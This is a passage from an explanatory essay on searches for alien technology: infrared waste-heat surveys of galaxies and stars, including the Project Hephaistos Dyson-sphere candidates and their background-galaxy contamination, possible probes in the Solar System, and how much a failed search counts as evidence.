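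A civilisation might have no detectable industrial gases because it gave up industry or because its development was stopped before the industrial age. Haqq-Misra and colleagues mention one suggestion that very old, sustainable civilisations would be unrecognisable to us, and another that their technosignatures might look like biosignatures. Biology might also produce something that looks like technology.

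### Waste heat from galaxies

Anything that uses energy eventually gives it off as heat. A Dyson sphere, a structure of solar collectors surrounding a star, would absorb visible light and emit infrared. At temperatures of 100 to 300 kelvin, it would shine most brightly at wavelengths between about 10 and 29 micrometres, where an ordinary star is faint. A search for this infrared light could find a civilisation that sends no signals, or even one that has died out, if its machines are still running.

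The Ĝ survey, which Jason Wright and colleagues began in 2014, looked for this waste heat from whole galaxies. In 2015 Griffith and colleagues published results for about 100,000 galaxies in images from WISE, a NASA infrared satellite. None converted more than 85 per cent of its starlight into infrared waste heat. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be converting more than 50 per cent, and dust warmed by young stars can produce the same glow.

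If one galaxy in 10,000 held an AI that used nearly all its starlight, the survey should have found about ten, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 20,000. Finding none is therefore good evidence against AIs that commonly spread and consume whole galaxies. But the survey would have missed an AI that used a tenth of a galaxy's light, and it provides little evidence about Hanson's rare and fast-moving grabby civilisations.

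### Waste heat from single stars

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched for Dyson spheres around individual stars in our Galaxy. They combined visible and infrared measurements of about five million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years). They then looked for stars that were brighter than expected at 12 and 22 micrometres, excluding any that showed signs of being young because young stars often have warm dust around them. Seven candidates remained, all red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Each seemed to emit between 7 and 17 per cent of its total light as excess infrared.

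The most likely natural explanation was a galaxy far behind the star. Some galaxies contain a giant black hole wrapped in hot dust, which makes them faint in visible light and very bright in the infrared. WISE blurs together everything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Circles of radius 6 arcseconds around five million stars cover about 44 square degrees of sky in total. If there were one dusty galaxy of this kind in every six square degrees, about seven stars would have one behind them by chance. Andrew Blain estimated in 2024 that there are enough of these galaxies to account for all seven candidates.

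*Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2024) soon reported radio sources close to three of the stars, labelled A, B and G. Sharper radio images placed the source near G more than 5 arcseconds from the star and showed that it was a distant galaxy with an active black hole.

The James Webb Space Telescope then observed D and E in 2025. If a Dyson sphere or a disc of dust were causing the excess, the telescope should have seen a single point of light at each position. In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) reported two objects in each case, a star and a galaxy about one arcsecond away. The star was brighter at 5.6 micrometres but the galaxy was brighter at 10 and 15, which showed that the excess heat came from the galaxies.

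Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, examined the other six candidates and three that the project had added later. They checked whether the infrared light was centred on the star and looked for faint neighbours in older images. They found significant evidence of contamination in B and C, suggestive evidence in A, and marginal evidence in E, F, H and J. Only D and I showed no obvious sign of contamination, and observations with Webb have since revealed a galaxy behind D. Candidate I may still be something unusual, but passing this test is only weak evidence for that, because D passed it too.

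If every candidate turns out to be a galaxy, and the search would have caught any sufficiently large Dyson sphere, then at 95 per cent confidence fewer than one in 1.7 million stars of the kind surveyed has one. At that rate, the Galaxy's 300 billion stars could still include up to 180,000 with such a sphere. The search is also insensitive to smaller projects, so it cannot test for agents that build on a small scale, which include most of those in the table.

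### Probes in the Solar System

Deadly probes and guards could be much closer to us than any Dyson sphere. If an agent stations one near every planet with life, there should be one in the Solar System, and telescopes or spacecraft could in principle find it.

This search has hardly begun. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed most of the Moon in enough detail to show an object several metres across, though it could be mistaken for a boulder. Ivliev's ten-kilogram probe could be smaller than a pixel. The sharpest camera orbiting Mars has covered only a few per cent of the surface. Neither set of images would show a machine buried under a few centimetres of dust.

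The asteroid belt is a better place to hide and has the raw materials a self-replicating probe would need. Suppose a probe ten metres across reflects 14 per cent of the sunlight that hits it, as many asteroids do. At 2.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, it would be about 400 times too faint for a single exposure by the Vera Rubin Observatory, a new survey telescope in Chile. An object at that distance would have to be about 200 metres across to be visible, and it would appear as a point of light among more than a million known asteroids. Astronomers would need a reason to look again, such as an odd colour or a change of orbit that gravity couldn't explain.

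### What a failed search is worth

Failing to find a probe matters only to the extent that the search would have found one. Let p be the probability that there is a probe in the Solar System, and d the chance that a search would find it if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

For someone who starts at 5 per cent, the result is:

| Chance that the search would find the probe | Probability of a probe after finding nothing |
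|---|---|
| 1% | 4.95% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

Even a perfect search of the Moon might belong in the top row. If a probe in the Solar System had only a 1 per cent chance of being on the Moon, searching every square metre there would have only a 1 per cent chance of finding it. This is why the lack of known artefacts hardly counts against an agent yet. Repeating the search wouldn't help much unless it covered different places or could detect smaller objects.

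A search that finds nothing is more informative if the hypothesis predicts something conspicuous. The Ĝ survey had an excellent chance of finding galaxies whose civilisations use nearly all the starlight, if such galaxies are at all common, so its failure to find any is strong evidence against their being common. A few decades of patchy radio searches are much weaker evidence against the existence of civilisations that rarely transmit.

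If the probe can hide from any search, d is zero and a search will find nothing whether the probe is there or not, so finding nothing can't favour either possibility over the other. For example, the starting probabilities might be 90 per cent for no probe, 5 per cent for one that a search could find and 5 per cent for a perfectly hidden one. If a search that would find the detectable kind nine times in ten finds nothing, these become about 94.2, 0.5 and 5.2 per cent. The hidden probe becomes slightly more likely because the detectable one has become less likely, but there being no probe is still 18 times as likely as there being a hidden one.

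A starting probability of 5 per cent was also very high for a perfectly hidden probe. Most builders of probes might not care whether we saw them, and many that did care would make mistakes. If one builder in ten wanted to hide, and one in ten of those could hide from every instrument we will ever have, a 5 per cent chance of a probe would include only a 0.05 per cent chance of a perfectly hidden one. Each ability added to a theory to explain why searches fail lowers the theory's starting probability, unless there is an independent reason to expect that ability.

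An agent that attacks others out of fear would hide because exposure could kill it, and a small dormant machine is hard to see because of its size. Neither needs perfect concealment, so better searches could still find them. The planetarium hypothesis is the weakest candidate. No survey could count against it, because the builders of the illusion can fake any observation, and it has to assume an enormous illusion to explain a sky that would look the same if nobody had built anything.

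### The finding that would most favour an agent

The strongest evidence for an agent would be a working machine in the Solar System that is much older than humanity and able to disable spacecraft or attack a planet. It would show that somebody had crossed interstellar space and had the means to stop us from doing the same. The explanations that life is rare, that civilisations destroy themselves, or that they stall without outside interference give no reason to expect such a machine.

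An alien machine of unknown purpose would be less decisive. Suppose that, before the discovery, harmless survey probes seemed three times as likely as guards or weapons. Finding the machine would make it almost certain that somebody had visited, but the chance that it was a guard or a weapon would be only 25 per cent. If engineers then found equipment on it that was 50 times as likely on a guard or a weapon as on a survey probe, that chance would rise to about 94 per cent.

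Finding many dead civilisations would be weaker evidence of an outside agent, even if they had all ended at the same stage. An attacker could have killed them, but so could a weapon that every civilisation learns to make, and the remains might look alike from a distance. The dates of the deaths might help distinguish the two, because a wave of destruction that spread outwards from one star, reaching planets a hundred light years away about a thousand years later, would be hard to explain by independent wars. Astronomers would need to date many deaths to see such a pattern, whereas finding one machine in the asteroid belt could be enough to start taking the idea of an agent seriously.

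The machine's surroundings would also be evidence. If it had been here for a hundred million years and the asteroids around it were untouched, its makers could have used the Solar System but left it alone. According to the replacement objection, such behaviour is unlikely, and nobody has yet found an example of it.
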